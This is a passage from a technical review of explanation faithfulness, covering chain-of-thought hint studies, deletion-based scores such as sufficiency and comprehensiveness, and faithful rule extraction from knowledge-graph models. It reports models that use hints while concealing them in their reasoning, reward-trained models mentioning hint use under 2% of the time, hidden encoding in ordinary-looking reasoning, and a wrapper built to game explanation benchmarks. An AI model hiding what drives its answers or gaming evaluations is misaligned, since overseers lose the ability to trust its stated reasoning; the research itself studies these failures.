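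Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They found that models followed cues such as a suggested answer, or a pattern in the position of earlier correct answers, while giving other reasons in their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues extended it in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward, the models learned to use the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

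Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026, using 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects, over 41,832 runs. In the roughly 10,000 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the rate at which the chain of thought acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Models acknowledged a professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer in only 35.5%.

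These percentages depend heavily on which person or program judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. On hints about a professor's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Young's second paper shows that two ways of measuring whether a model acknowledges a hint can give very different rates. One is a search for keywords, such as "professor", "expert" or "authority", run separately on the model's reasoning and on the answer shown to the user. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the reasoning contained such a word in 97.5% of cases, whereas a language model acting as judge had put the acknowledgment rate for this kind of hint at 53.9%. A keyword search counts "The professor suggests B, but let me work it out" as an acknowledgment,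 even if the model then picks B and gives unrelated reasons. A judge may reject that sentence because the model doesn't say there that the opinion affected its answer. Neither reading is obviously wrong, but anyone comparing rates from different studies needs to know which one each study used.

The keyword search is more useful for comparing the two texts. In Young's 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that the hint favored, the keywords appeared as follows:

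| Reasoning | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Mentioned | 32.4% |
| Mentioned | Not mentioned | 55.4% |
| Not mentioned | Mentioned | 0.5% |
| Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is an extreme case, since none of its 819 final answers contained a keyword, although 93% of its reasoning texts did. A user who reads only the short explanation in a model's answer may therefore miss a cause that the model stated in its reasoning. In some of the 10,506 cases, though, the hint may have had no influence, because the model could have chosen the same wrong option without it.

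Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning can affect the answer even when it leaves out a hint. For example, a hint might make a model favor option B, and the written steps might then lead it to keep or drop B. Even when a model mentions the hint, the rest of its reasoning may be unfaithful. It may mention a professor's opinion and then add five more reasons that had no effect on the answer.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how a hint affects the rest of a model's reasoning. They gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 accounts of real-life moral situations whose readers strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its final answer. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint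 95% of the time.

In this experiment, most of the reasoning written after a hint made no difference to the answer. That reasoning could still be honest about the hint. If a model wrote "The expert thinks the author did nothing wrong, and I will go along with that", the statement could be accurate, but it would not change an answer that the hint had already fixed. The result comes from one small model and a task on which a person can give an opinion without much reasoning.

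### Cutting, corrupting and resampling the reasoning

In the second kind of experiment, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and rewording steps. For the Erin question, a tester might stop the model after "Erin is cold" and ask for the answer, or change the next step to "so she is smooth" and let the model continue. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues found the influence of the written reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

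Both outcomes are hard to interpret. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have read the mistake and corrected it without saying so. If the answer changes after the tester cuts the reasoning short, the model may have needed the content of the missing words, or it may have needed only the extra computation, since it performs a full round of calculation for each word it writes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites experiments in which meaningless filler text preserved much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to replace the missing steps with meaningless text of the same length.

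Somov and colleagues' edited checklists and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's invented-word puzzles avoid some of this ambiguity because the tester knows what the new answer should be after each edit. But the model did not write the edited text and may respond to it in unusual ways.

Du and colleagues leave the text as it is. At each point in a chain of thought, they have the model continue 50 times from there and count how often it reaches its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is the change in that proportion:

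```
V(t) = probability of reaching the original answer after steps 1 to t
advantage of step t = V(t) − V(t−1)
```

In a competition geometry problem, a model checked its work twice, and the two checks look equally important in the text. When it checked whether it had misread the problem, the probability of its final answer did not change. When it checked whether it had placed a point incorrectly, the probability rose from about 52% to about 94% because it found a sign error.

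Du and colleagues then tested whether language models, acting as judges, could identify the important steps by reading the text. Such steps were rare, about 2% of the total in one set of responses. The best judge without training for the task scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the response ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% when it ended in a right one. The researchers suggest that an obvious mistake is easier to spot than the step that made a solution work. The models whose reasoning they studied had at most 8 billion weights.

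A step with an advantage of zero may still matter to the answer. Suppose a model is so good at logic puzzles that it would work out "Erin is rough" however it continued. Writing that step changes no probabilities, but replacing it with "Erin is smooth" could change the answer. Du and colleagues give a similar example and accept that such steps score zero, because they want to measure which steps changed the model's course. A tester who wants to know whether the model uses a step needs to edit it.

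### When the written steps carry the computation

There is good reason to expect some chains of thought to help produce the answer. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before producing the next word. Nwadike and colleagues explain that this prevents it from reliably solving problems where the number of steps grows with the input, such as many kinds of search. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, in an idealized setting, a model allowed t written steps can carry out any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

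The proof concerns what a model can do with written steps, so we need experiments to show what models actually do. Emmons and colleagues (2025), cited by Du and colleagues, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. Du and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this. The models' responses to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, almost always contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. Fewer of their responses to easier school-level problems contained such a step.

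This may also help explain the poor results of hint experiments. When a hint suggests an answer, the model can copy it, so the reasoning it would otherwise need becomes optional. Low acknowledgment rates on such questions may therefore be weak evidence about problems that the model has to work through.

Wang accepts that written steps can be essential in some tasks, but argues that researchers should assume by default that reasoning takes place in a model's hidden states. Wang cites, among other evidence, a study in which researchers could predict from the hidden states whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. Even when a model does need the text, it may not use the words as a reader would understand them. Young notes that Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can encode information in reasoning that looks ordinary. Difficulty alone doesn't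 guarantee that a model relies on its written steps. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's study, the smaller model relied on them less as the puzzles got longer.

The puzzles researchers have used to develop proof-writing networks are at the easy end of this range, since networks like the one Clark and colleagues trained can answer nearly all of them without writing any steps. Because such a network can answer without a proof, only the system's design can ensure that it uses one.

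## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness: testing an explanation by deleting input

If a model can answer a question without its proof, a tester needs another way to find out whether the facts in the proof affected the answer. To do this, the tester can measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness by deleting parts of the text and asking the question again.

### How the two scores work

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined both scores for rationales, the parts of a text that supposedly support an answer. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets, covering tasks such as classifying movie reviews and checking claims against Wikipedia, in which people marked the words or sentences that justify each answer. Comparing a model's rationales with the human ones measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues compare the model's confidence on different versions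 of the text:

```
sufficiency       = m(x)_j − m(r)_j
comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j
```

Here x is the full text, r is the rationale, and x \ r is the text without the rationale. The model's answer to the full text is j, and m(...)_j is the probability it gives that answer for each version of the text. A good rationale has low sufficiency, because this probability should be almost as high with the rationale alone as with the full text. It has high comprehensiveness, because the probability should fall when the rationale is removed. Several later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. From here on, lower sufficiency is always better.

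Suppose a model reads the Erin puzzle in English, answers that she is quiet and gives the two-step proof. The rationale is the three sentences the proof uses, which are "Erin is cold" and the two rules. Suppose also that the model's confidence in "yes" is 0.95 on the full text, 0.90 on the three sentences alone and 0.10 without them. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the proof does well on both.

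The Erin network, by contrast, responds only to the name in the question. The question still names Erin after every deletion, so the network's confidence stays at 0.95 and both scores are zero. Zero is a good score for sufficiency, so a tester who checked only sufficiency would have accepted the proof. But it is a bad score for comprehensiveness, because it means that deleting the proof's premises made no difference.

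DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these scores to systems in which one network selects words and another answers from them, because they considered such systems faithful by construction. In Jacovi and Goldberg's review about Iran, the selector had already determined the answer, which shows why these systems need testing too.

### Averages, baselines and partial deletion

Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of picking out a rationale, so someone has to decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues avoid relying on a single choice by averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words:

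```
average comprehensiveness
   = 1/(|B| + 1) × sum over k = 0, ..., |B| of [ m(x)_j − m(x \ r_k)_j ]
```

|B| is the number of cut-offs, in this case five, and r_k contains the words above cut-off k, with k = 0 meaning that the tester deletes nothing. Average sufficiency works the same way. DeYoung and colleagues also scored words in random order, because a score of 0.19 means little without something to compare it with. These are some of their results for movie reviews:

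| Source of the importance scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple formula to the changes in the model's output, had the highest comprehensiveness. Attention weights agreed best with the words people had marked, so the more plausible explanation did not score better for faithfulness. However, LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it identifies important words in much the same way that the scores test them.

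Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that a model's default answer can distort both scores. One of their models detected personal attacks in comments on Wikipedia, and when it received no text at all, it answered "no attack". For one harmless comment, the human rationale was empty because there was no attack to mark. The empty rationale got a sufficiency score of about 0.03, which is almost perfect, and a comprehensiveness score of 0. To correct for this, Carton and colleagues divide by the difference between the model's confidence on the full text and on no text:

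```
null difference              = m(x)_j − m(empty text)_j
normalized sufficiency       = sufficiency / null difference
normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference
```

The normalized scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1. For the harmless comment, the null difference is also 0.03, so normalized sufficiency is 1, the worst possible score. If the model in the Erin example had a confidence of 0.05 without text, the null difference would be 0.90, normalized sufficiency about 0.06, and normalized comprehensiveness about 0.94. For the Erin network, the null difference is zero, so the division is impossible, but a null difference of zero already means that the text had no effect on the answer.

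Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed "soft" versions of both scores. They point out that ordinary deletion treats all the selected words alike. If two explanation methods pick the same two words but disagree about which matters more, they get the same score. Zhao and Aletras instead delete part of each word, by setting some of the numbers that represent it in the network to zero at random. How many they delete depends on the word's importance a, which lies between 0 and 1:

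```
soft sufficiency:        keep each number with probability a
soft comprehensiveness:  keep each number with probability 1 − a
```

If "cold" has an importance of 0.9, the model receives about 90% of the numbers that represent the word in the sufficiency test and about 10% in the comprehensiveness test. The tester then measures the drop in confidence as before. Zhao and Aletras also hoped that partial deletion would produce inputs more like those the model saw in training.

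To compare the two versions, they counted how often each measure gave a real explanation method a better score than random importance scores. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases and ordinary comprehensiveness in 39.4%. For soft and ordinary sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions did clearly better on this test, but even the highest figure is only slightly above one half. The test also assumes that real explanation methods are more faithful than random ones. For images, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) found that several popular methods did no better than random guesses at identifying the important pixels.

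### When a faithful proof scores badly

With the extra rule "tall things are quiet", the Erin puzzle has a second proof. Suppose the model uses the two-step proof about coldness, which makes that proof a faithful explanation. If a tester deletes its three premises, the model can still reach the same answer from the fact that Erin is tall, and its confidence might fall only to 0.94. The faithful proof's comprehensiveness would then be 0.01, almost as bad as the Erin network's score.

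Carton and colleagues found a real case of this. A Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the human rationale covered only one. Deleting that attack gave a comprehensiveness score of 0.001, because the other attack was still there.

A score this low is reasonable if a rationale is supposed to include everything that supports an answer, which is what DeYoung and colleagues designed comprehensiveness to measure. But a proof only needs to show one way to derive its conclusion. A tester who suspects there is a second proof can delete the premises of both and see whether the model's confidence drops. This is practical with two or three proofs, but in a puzzle with thousands, deleting the premises of every one might leave almost no text.

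Carton and colleagues also developed a way to examine how the parts of a rationale work together. They move randomly chosen words out of the rationale, a few more each time, and track both scores. If the words duplicate each other, sufficiency gets worse slowly, because any one of them is enough, but comprehensiveness falls quickly, because the deleted text no longer includes all of them. If the words only work in combination, sufficiency gets worse quickly and comprehensiveness falls slowly. The Erin proof is an example, because the model needs all three premises. In the six datasets they studied, rationales for classifying a single text tended to contain duplicates, while the parts of a rationale depended more on each other when the model had to compare a document with a question or claim.

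### When different computations get the same score

The scores can also overrate an explanation's faithfulness. A step-by-step model might work out that Erin is rough and then that she is quiet. A pattern matcher might instead have learned to answer "yes" whenever the text contains three sentences of the form "X is A", "A things are B" and "B things are C", and the question is whether X is C, without ever working out that Erin is rough.

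Suppose the step-by-step model and the pattern matcher have the same confidence for every possible selection of sentences from the puzzle. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on these confidences, so both models get the same scores for any rationale made of whole sentences, even if the scores are averaged or normalized. But the two-step proof is faithful only to the step-by-step model, because the pattern matcher never derives the proof's intermediate conclusion.

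Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores do not depend on a proof's steps. To calculate them, a tester turns the proof into a set of sentences to keep or delete, and discards the order of the steps and the intermediate conclusions. Changing "Therefore Erin is rough" to "Therefore Erin is smooth" would not change the scores. To find out which steps a model took, a tester would have to edit the steps or look inside the model, as researchers have done with chains of thought.

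Here are the invented scores for the same two-step proof in all four cases:

| Model and puzzle | Is the proof faithful? | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step model, original puzzle | Yes | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matcher, original puzzle | No | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Step-by-step model, puzzle with the extra rule | Yes | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Erin network, original puzzle | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |

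### Text unlike anything in training

Deleting words from a movie review that were identified as important in an explanation can leave text unlike the reviews the model was trained on. The model's confidence may then drop because the text is strange rather than because those words mattered.

Hooker and colleagues showed how large this effect can be in image recognition. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average color, the accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, but the original network couldn't use it.

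They therefore proposed deleting the supposedly important pixels from all the training and test images, training a new network, and measuring its accuracy. If the pixels were important, the new network should do badly. The method takes a lot of computation, because they had to repeat the training five times for every explanation method and every level of deletion. It also judges an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether one particular explanation is faithful. The retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations, and it might learn to use information that the original ignored. Duplicated information is still a problem, since accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone.

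Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another flaw in this approach. They blurred the maps that show which pixels an explanation method ranks as important. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the scores in 74 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and 76 of 81 with another. This is probably because deleting pixels according to a blurred map removes solid patches of the image, which are harder to fill in from their surroundings than scattered pixels. When they deleted half of each bird photograph at random, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered and only 28% if they formed a single block.

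Song and colleagues also prove that a score can improve when an explanation loses all its information about the model. Suppose the correct answer is always the first of two digits, and an explanation method marks whichever digit the model appears to have relied on, which is sometimes the second. Changing the method to always mark the first digit makes its output independent of the model. The score still improves, because deleting the first digit always makes the answer impossible to recover.

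Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a different reason why strange text is a problem. They argue that when a tester deletes words and a particular model's confidence drops, the deletion is certainly the cause, because nothing else changed. They object to how people interpret the result. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model had no data on text with missing words, so its response may depend on accidents such as the random numbers it started training with.

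One example is a model that learns to judge whether single words are positive or negative. A tester deletes a word by replacing it with a mask symbol. This symbol never appeared in training, so the model cannot have learned from the data how to respond to it, yet every explanation score depends on that response.

Hase and colleagues' solution is to add a copy of each training example with many of the words masked at random and the same correct answer. This lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. When they chose the best of many random rationales for questions about Wikipedia passages, average comprehensiveness was 0.56 for ordinary models but 0.32 for those also trained on masked text. Part of the higher score apparently came from the ordinary models' erratic responses to unfamiliar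 text.

Training a model on masked text lets a tester judge individual explanations, which Hooker and colleagues' method does not. But this only works for models trained that way. If a bank or hospital already uses an ordinary model, training another one on masked text would produce explanations of the new model, not the one in use.

The objection is weaker for logic puzzles. Deleting whole facts and rules from the Erin puzzle leaves a shorter puzzle, which may well resemble some in the training data.

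### Raising the scores on purpose

An explanation method can get a good score by searching directly for rationales that score well. Hase and colleagues typically allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model per text. Within that limit, trying random rationales and keeping the one with the best sufficiency beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. Choosing a rationale this way is fine if the user wants to know which words are enough for the model's answer. But the high score then results from the search, so the tester needs other evidence that the rationale is faithful in any broader sense.

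Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, improved the scores without changing the explanations. They put an ordinary model inside a wrapper with a second network, which they trained to recognize whether an input is an original text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale missing. In the last two cases, the second network also identifies which answer the rationale supported.

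If the input is an original text, the wrapper passes it to the ordinary model and returns that model's answer. For the answer that the rationale supported, the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 when given the rationale alone and 0 when the rationale is missing. In the first Erin example, confidence on the original text would stay at 0.95, while confidence on the rationale alone would rise from 0.90 to 1 and confidence without the rationale would fall from 0.10 to 0. Sufficiency would be −0.05 and comprehensiveness 0.95, the best scores possible without changing the model's confidence on the original text.

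Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on movie reviews with several explanation methods. One was integrated gradients, which gradually changes the input from a blank to the actual review and adds up how the model's output responds along the way.

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
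| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The wrapper did not change the predictions or explanations for the original reviews, but random explanations with the wrapper scored far higher on comprehensiveness than any of the real methods without it. Sufficiency improved less, from 0.11 to 0.09 for attention weights, because the ordinary model was already fairly confident when it saw only the rationale.

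The experiment shows that a high score is weak evidence when the developer wanted one and the tester can't inspect the system. It doesn't show that scores for ordinary models are inflated, because nobody would build this wrapper by accident. Training the underlying model on masked text probably wouldn't help, since the wrapper only has to detect missing words. Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test that uses a separate model trained on masked text, by choosing rationales that encode the answer.

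### Three measures with three different winners

Honest testers can also reach opposite conclusions by using different measures. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each part of the input a number. It treats these numbers as predictions of how much the model's confidence will drop if a tester changes or removes parts of the input:

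```
infidelity = average of (predicted drop − actual drop)²
```

Lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs. Its confidence is 1 when all four are present. In their example, the tester removes one input at a time to calculate infidelity, and the confidence drops by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. They then compare three explanations, taking the two inputs with the highest numbers as the rationale for the other two scores:

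| Explanation | Numbers for the four inputs | Rationale | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | Inputs 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | Inputs 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | Inputs 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A is best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness, so any two of these measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. A perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one input, but it has the worst sufficiency because the model's confidence is only 0.05 when it is given just inputs 1 and 2. Input 1 matters a great deal when the other inputs are present but very little when most of them are missing.

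Shanklin and colleagues argue that the three measures disagree because they test different claims, not because of measurement error. Highlighting a sentence could mean that the answer depends on it, or that it is enough to produce the answer. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't settle which claim it makes. They conclude that researchers have to justify their choice of measure by how people will use the explanation.

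Their main example is credit. When lenders in the United States reject an application, they must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The rule's purposes include discouraging discrimination and helping applicants correct errors and improve their chances. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method that divides responsibility for the applicant's risk score among the contributing factors and names the largest contributors.

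Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

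Changing one factor at a time would reveal this, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a lender adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one has no effect. The Erin puzzle with two proofs has the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a single rule for choosing the reasons.

The same reasoning applies to proofs. Someone contesting the answer about Erin needs to know whether that answer would change without "Erin is cold", which is closer to what comprehensiveness measures. Someone who wants to know whether the cited facts alone would be enough for the model needs sufficiency. An engineer who wants to find the step where the model went wrong needs a different test.

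### Where the scores are still useful

The scores work best for comparing several explanations of one model, using the same deletion method and random explanations as a baseline. If an explanation method doesn't score better than random, users have little reason to trust it. Comprehensiveness can also expose a proof that has nothing to do with the answer, like the Erin network's. A score near zero gives the tester a reason to look for a second proof, though it doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful. If there is no second proof, the model probably didn't use the facts that its proof cites.

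Comparisons between models are much riskier. On five of six datasets, Carton and colleagues found that human rationales had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than for much simpler models. Both scores could also keep changing during training after accuracy had settled. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that the choice between ordinary and soft deletion could affect the result. They divided each score by the score for random explanations. In French, ordinary comprehensiveness was 1.51 for a model trained only on French and 1.06 for a multilingual one. With soft deletion, both scored about 1.10.

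Researchers still use both scores, sometimes in simpler forms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the model's answer changes after a deletion, instead of measuring how much confidence the model loses. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that deletion-based measures can disagree and that they don't suit explanations in ordinary language. A model's written reasoning is not part of the question it received, so deleting words from the question doesn't directly test that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adapts the idea to chains of thought by blocking the model's attention to parts of the text and measuring how its answer probabilities change. For sufficiency, it gives the chain of thought to a separate model and measures how uncertain that model is about the answer.

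## Rules extracted from trained models: when they match the model and when they do not

Deleting parts of a text tests one explanation of one answer, but a list of rules extracted from a trained model has to account for every answer the model could give. For some models, researchers can prove whether a list does this. Most of this work concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts such as "Alice has met Bob" and "Bob has flu". Even the largest knowledge graphs are incomplete, and the models predict the missing facts.

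### Predicting facts by multiplying matrices

Neural-LP, the system introduced in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017), and its successor DRUM both predict facts by following chains of links. They store each relation as a matrix, a table of numbers with a row and a column for everything in the database. An entry is 1 if the relation holds between the row's item and the column's item, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Alice has met Bob and Carol, who both have flu:

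```
contact:    (Alice, Bob) = 1     (Alice, Carol) = 1
diagnose:   (Bob, flu) = 1       (Carol, flu) = 1

entry (Alice, flu) of contact × diagnose  =  1·1 + 1·1  =  2
```

The product has a 2 in this position because two paths lead from Alice to flu, one through Bob and one through Carol. *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) explains that multiplying matrices in this way always counts paths.

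Nobody tells the model which relations matter for predicting flu. At each step of the chain, it uses a weighted mixture of all the matrices, and training sets the weights. DRUM also adds up the results of several sub-models, each with its own weights:

```
score(x, y) = entry (x, y) of   Σ_i  Π_j  ( Σ_k  a(i, j, k) · M_k )
```

M_k is the matrix for relation k, and a(i, j, k) is that relation's weight, from 0 to 1, at step j of sub-model i. Extra matrices let a chain follow a relation backwards or skip a step. The model predicts the fact if the score is above a threshold.

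Training raises the scores of known facts. *DegreEmbed* (2021) notes that Neural-LP must remove a fact from the graph before scoring it, because otherwise the direct link would influence the score.

### Reading rules off the weights

Multiplying out the brackets in the formula gives a sum over every possible chain of relations. Each chain corresponds to a rule, and the product of the weights along the chain is the rule's confidence score. If "contact" has a weight of 0.9 at the first step and "diagnose" has 0.8 at the second, this rule scores 0.72:

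```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y).
```

This rule means that anyone who has met a person with a disease has that disease too. DRUM adds up the scores a rule gets from all of the model's sub-models. Researchers then extract the rules that score above some cut-off.

Sadeghian and colleagues designed DRUM because a single set of weights can give high scores to wrong rules. Suppose a model should learn that someone's uncle is either the brother of their parent or the husband of their aunt. "Brother" and "husband" each get a weight of 0.5 at the first step, and "parent" and "aunt" each get 0.5 at the second. Both correct rules then score 0.25, but so does "the husband of their parent", who would usually be their father. With two sub-models, DRUM can keep the two rules separate. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that with enough sub-models, it can represent any set of rules without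 mixing them in this way.

They also asked two computer science students to read each system's rules about families, from the highest score down, and stop at the first wrong one. For "sister", the students accepted 10 rules from DRUM and 3 from Neural-LP before finding an error. For "uncle", they accepted 6 from each. This test measures whether the rules are true of families, so it is closer to testing plausibility than faithfulness.

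Sadeghian and colleagues called both systems "fully-interpretable" because each predicts using only learned rules. That does not establish that the extracted list of rules matches the model's predictions.

### Soundness and completeness

*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022) criticized the habit of saying, without justification, that extracted rules explain or approximate a model. It showed that Neural-LP's rules can derive facts the model doesn't predict, and can miss facts it does predict. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, extended the analysis to DRUM. Both papers rely on two definitions:

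```
R is sound for M:       R(D) ⊆ M(D)   for every dataset D
R is complete for M:    M(D) ⊆ R(D)   for every dataset D
```

A dataset D is any finite set of facts. M(D) is the set of facts that the model predicts from D, and R(D) is the set of facts derived by one round of applying the rules to D. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Rules are sound if they derive only facts that the model predicts, and complete if they derive every fact that the model predicts.

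Whether a rule is sound for a model does not depend on whether the rule is true. For the Erin network, "cold things are quiet" is unsound, because Anne is cold and the network's confidence that she is quiet is only 0.5. Although "anything named Erin is quiet" is a bad rule, it is sound for this network.

These conditions are much stricter than Craven and Shavlik's fidelity score because they cover every possible dataset instead of a sample of test cases. Wang and colleagues call rules that meet both conditions "faithful", but the conditions, like the fidelity score, concern only the model's outputs, not how it computes them.

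### A model that counts

Wang and colleagues give an example in which the usual extraction method cannot succeed. Their DRUM model has one sub-model and two steps. "Contact" has a weight of 1 at the first step, "diagnose" has a weight of 1 at the second, and all other weights are 0. Alice's score for flu is therefore the number of flu patients she has met. The prediction threshold is 1.5, so the model predicts that she has flu only if she has met at least two.

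The only rule to extract is the one shown above, which scores 1 × 1 = 1. A cut-off of 1.5 excludes the rule, so nothing explains the model's prediction when Alice has met two patients. A cut-off of 0.5 includes it, but the rule predicts that Alice has flu after meeting one patient, and the model does not. Every other cut-off either excludes or includes the rule, so it has one of the same two problems.

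Wang and colleagues repair the rule by requiring two different patients:

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, P), contact(X, Q),
                  diagnose(P, Y), diagnose(Q, Y),  P ≠ Q.
```

Without the last condition, P and Q could both be Bob, and one contact would still be enough.

| Flu patients Alice has met | Model's score | Model | Original rule, cut-off 1.5 | Original rule, cut-off 0.5 | Repaired rule |
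|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Two theorems cover DRUM models in general. The first is that extracted rules are sound if the cut-off is at least as high as the model's prediction threshold. Since no weight is negative, one match of such a rule is enough to push a fact's score over the threshold, and nothing else in the dataset can lower it. The second is that, for some models, any lower cut-off lets in an unsound rule.

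The second theorem is that some DRUM models match no Datalog program. The flu model shows why. Suppose a program that does not mention Carol by name could prove that Alice has flu from her contacts with Bob and Carol. Replacing "Carol" with "Bob" throughout the proof would give another valid proof, from a dataset with only one patient. But the model would not predict flu from that dataset, because its count would drop from two to one. The repaired rule avoids this problem by using "≠", which ordinary Datalog lacks.

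Wang and colleagues trained DRUM models on 12 datasets and set the cut-off equal to the prediction threshold, which guaranteed that the extracted rules were sound. At each of the four thresholds they tried, the rules accounted for less than 7% of the models' predictions. In 5 of the 48 combinations of dataset and threshold, they accounted for none.

### Getting the rules to match

Wang and colleagues prove that rules with "≠" can match any DRUM model exactly, and give an algorithm for finding them. The algorithm has to consider combinations of chains, because two chains with weights of 0.8 could together pass a threshold of 1.5 when neither could alone. It also has to consider how many times each chain occurs. This number has a limit, because a chain that occurs often enough passes the threshold by itself. In the flu model, the limit is two.

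Even so, the algorithm is often impractical. With 11 relations, each usable in both directions, there are 22 × 22 = 484 two-step chains. If each chain can occur zero, one or two times, there are 3^484 combinations to check, a number with 231 digits.

One alternative is to explain only the predictions for a particular dataset. A second algorithm by Wang and colleagues finds rules that are sound on any dataset and account for all the model's predictions on this one. It took less than three minutes on each of their benchmarks. This would suit a database that rarely changes, but new facts could lead to predictions that the rules don't cover.

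The other option is to change the model. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* did this for Neural-LP and reported accuracy comparable to the original model's. For DRUM, Wang and colleagues replaced the sums with maxima, so a fact's score is the weight of the best chain instead of a total over all chains. In this version, called MMDRUM, the rules that score above the prediction threshold are always sound and complete, and listing them is quick.

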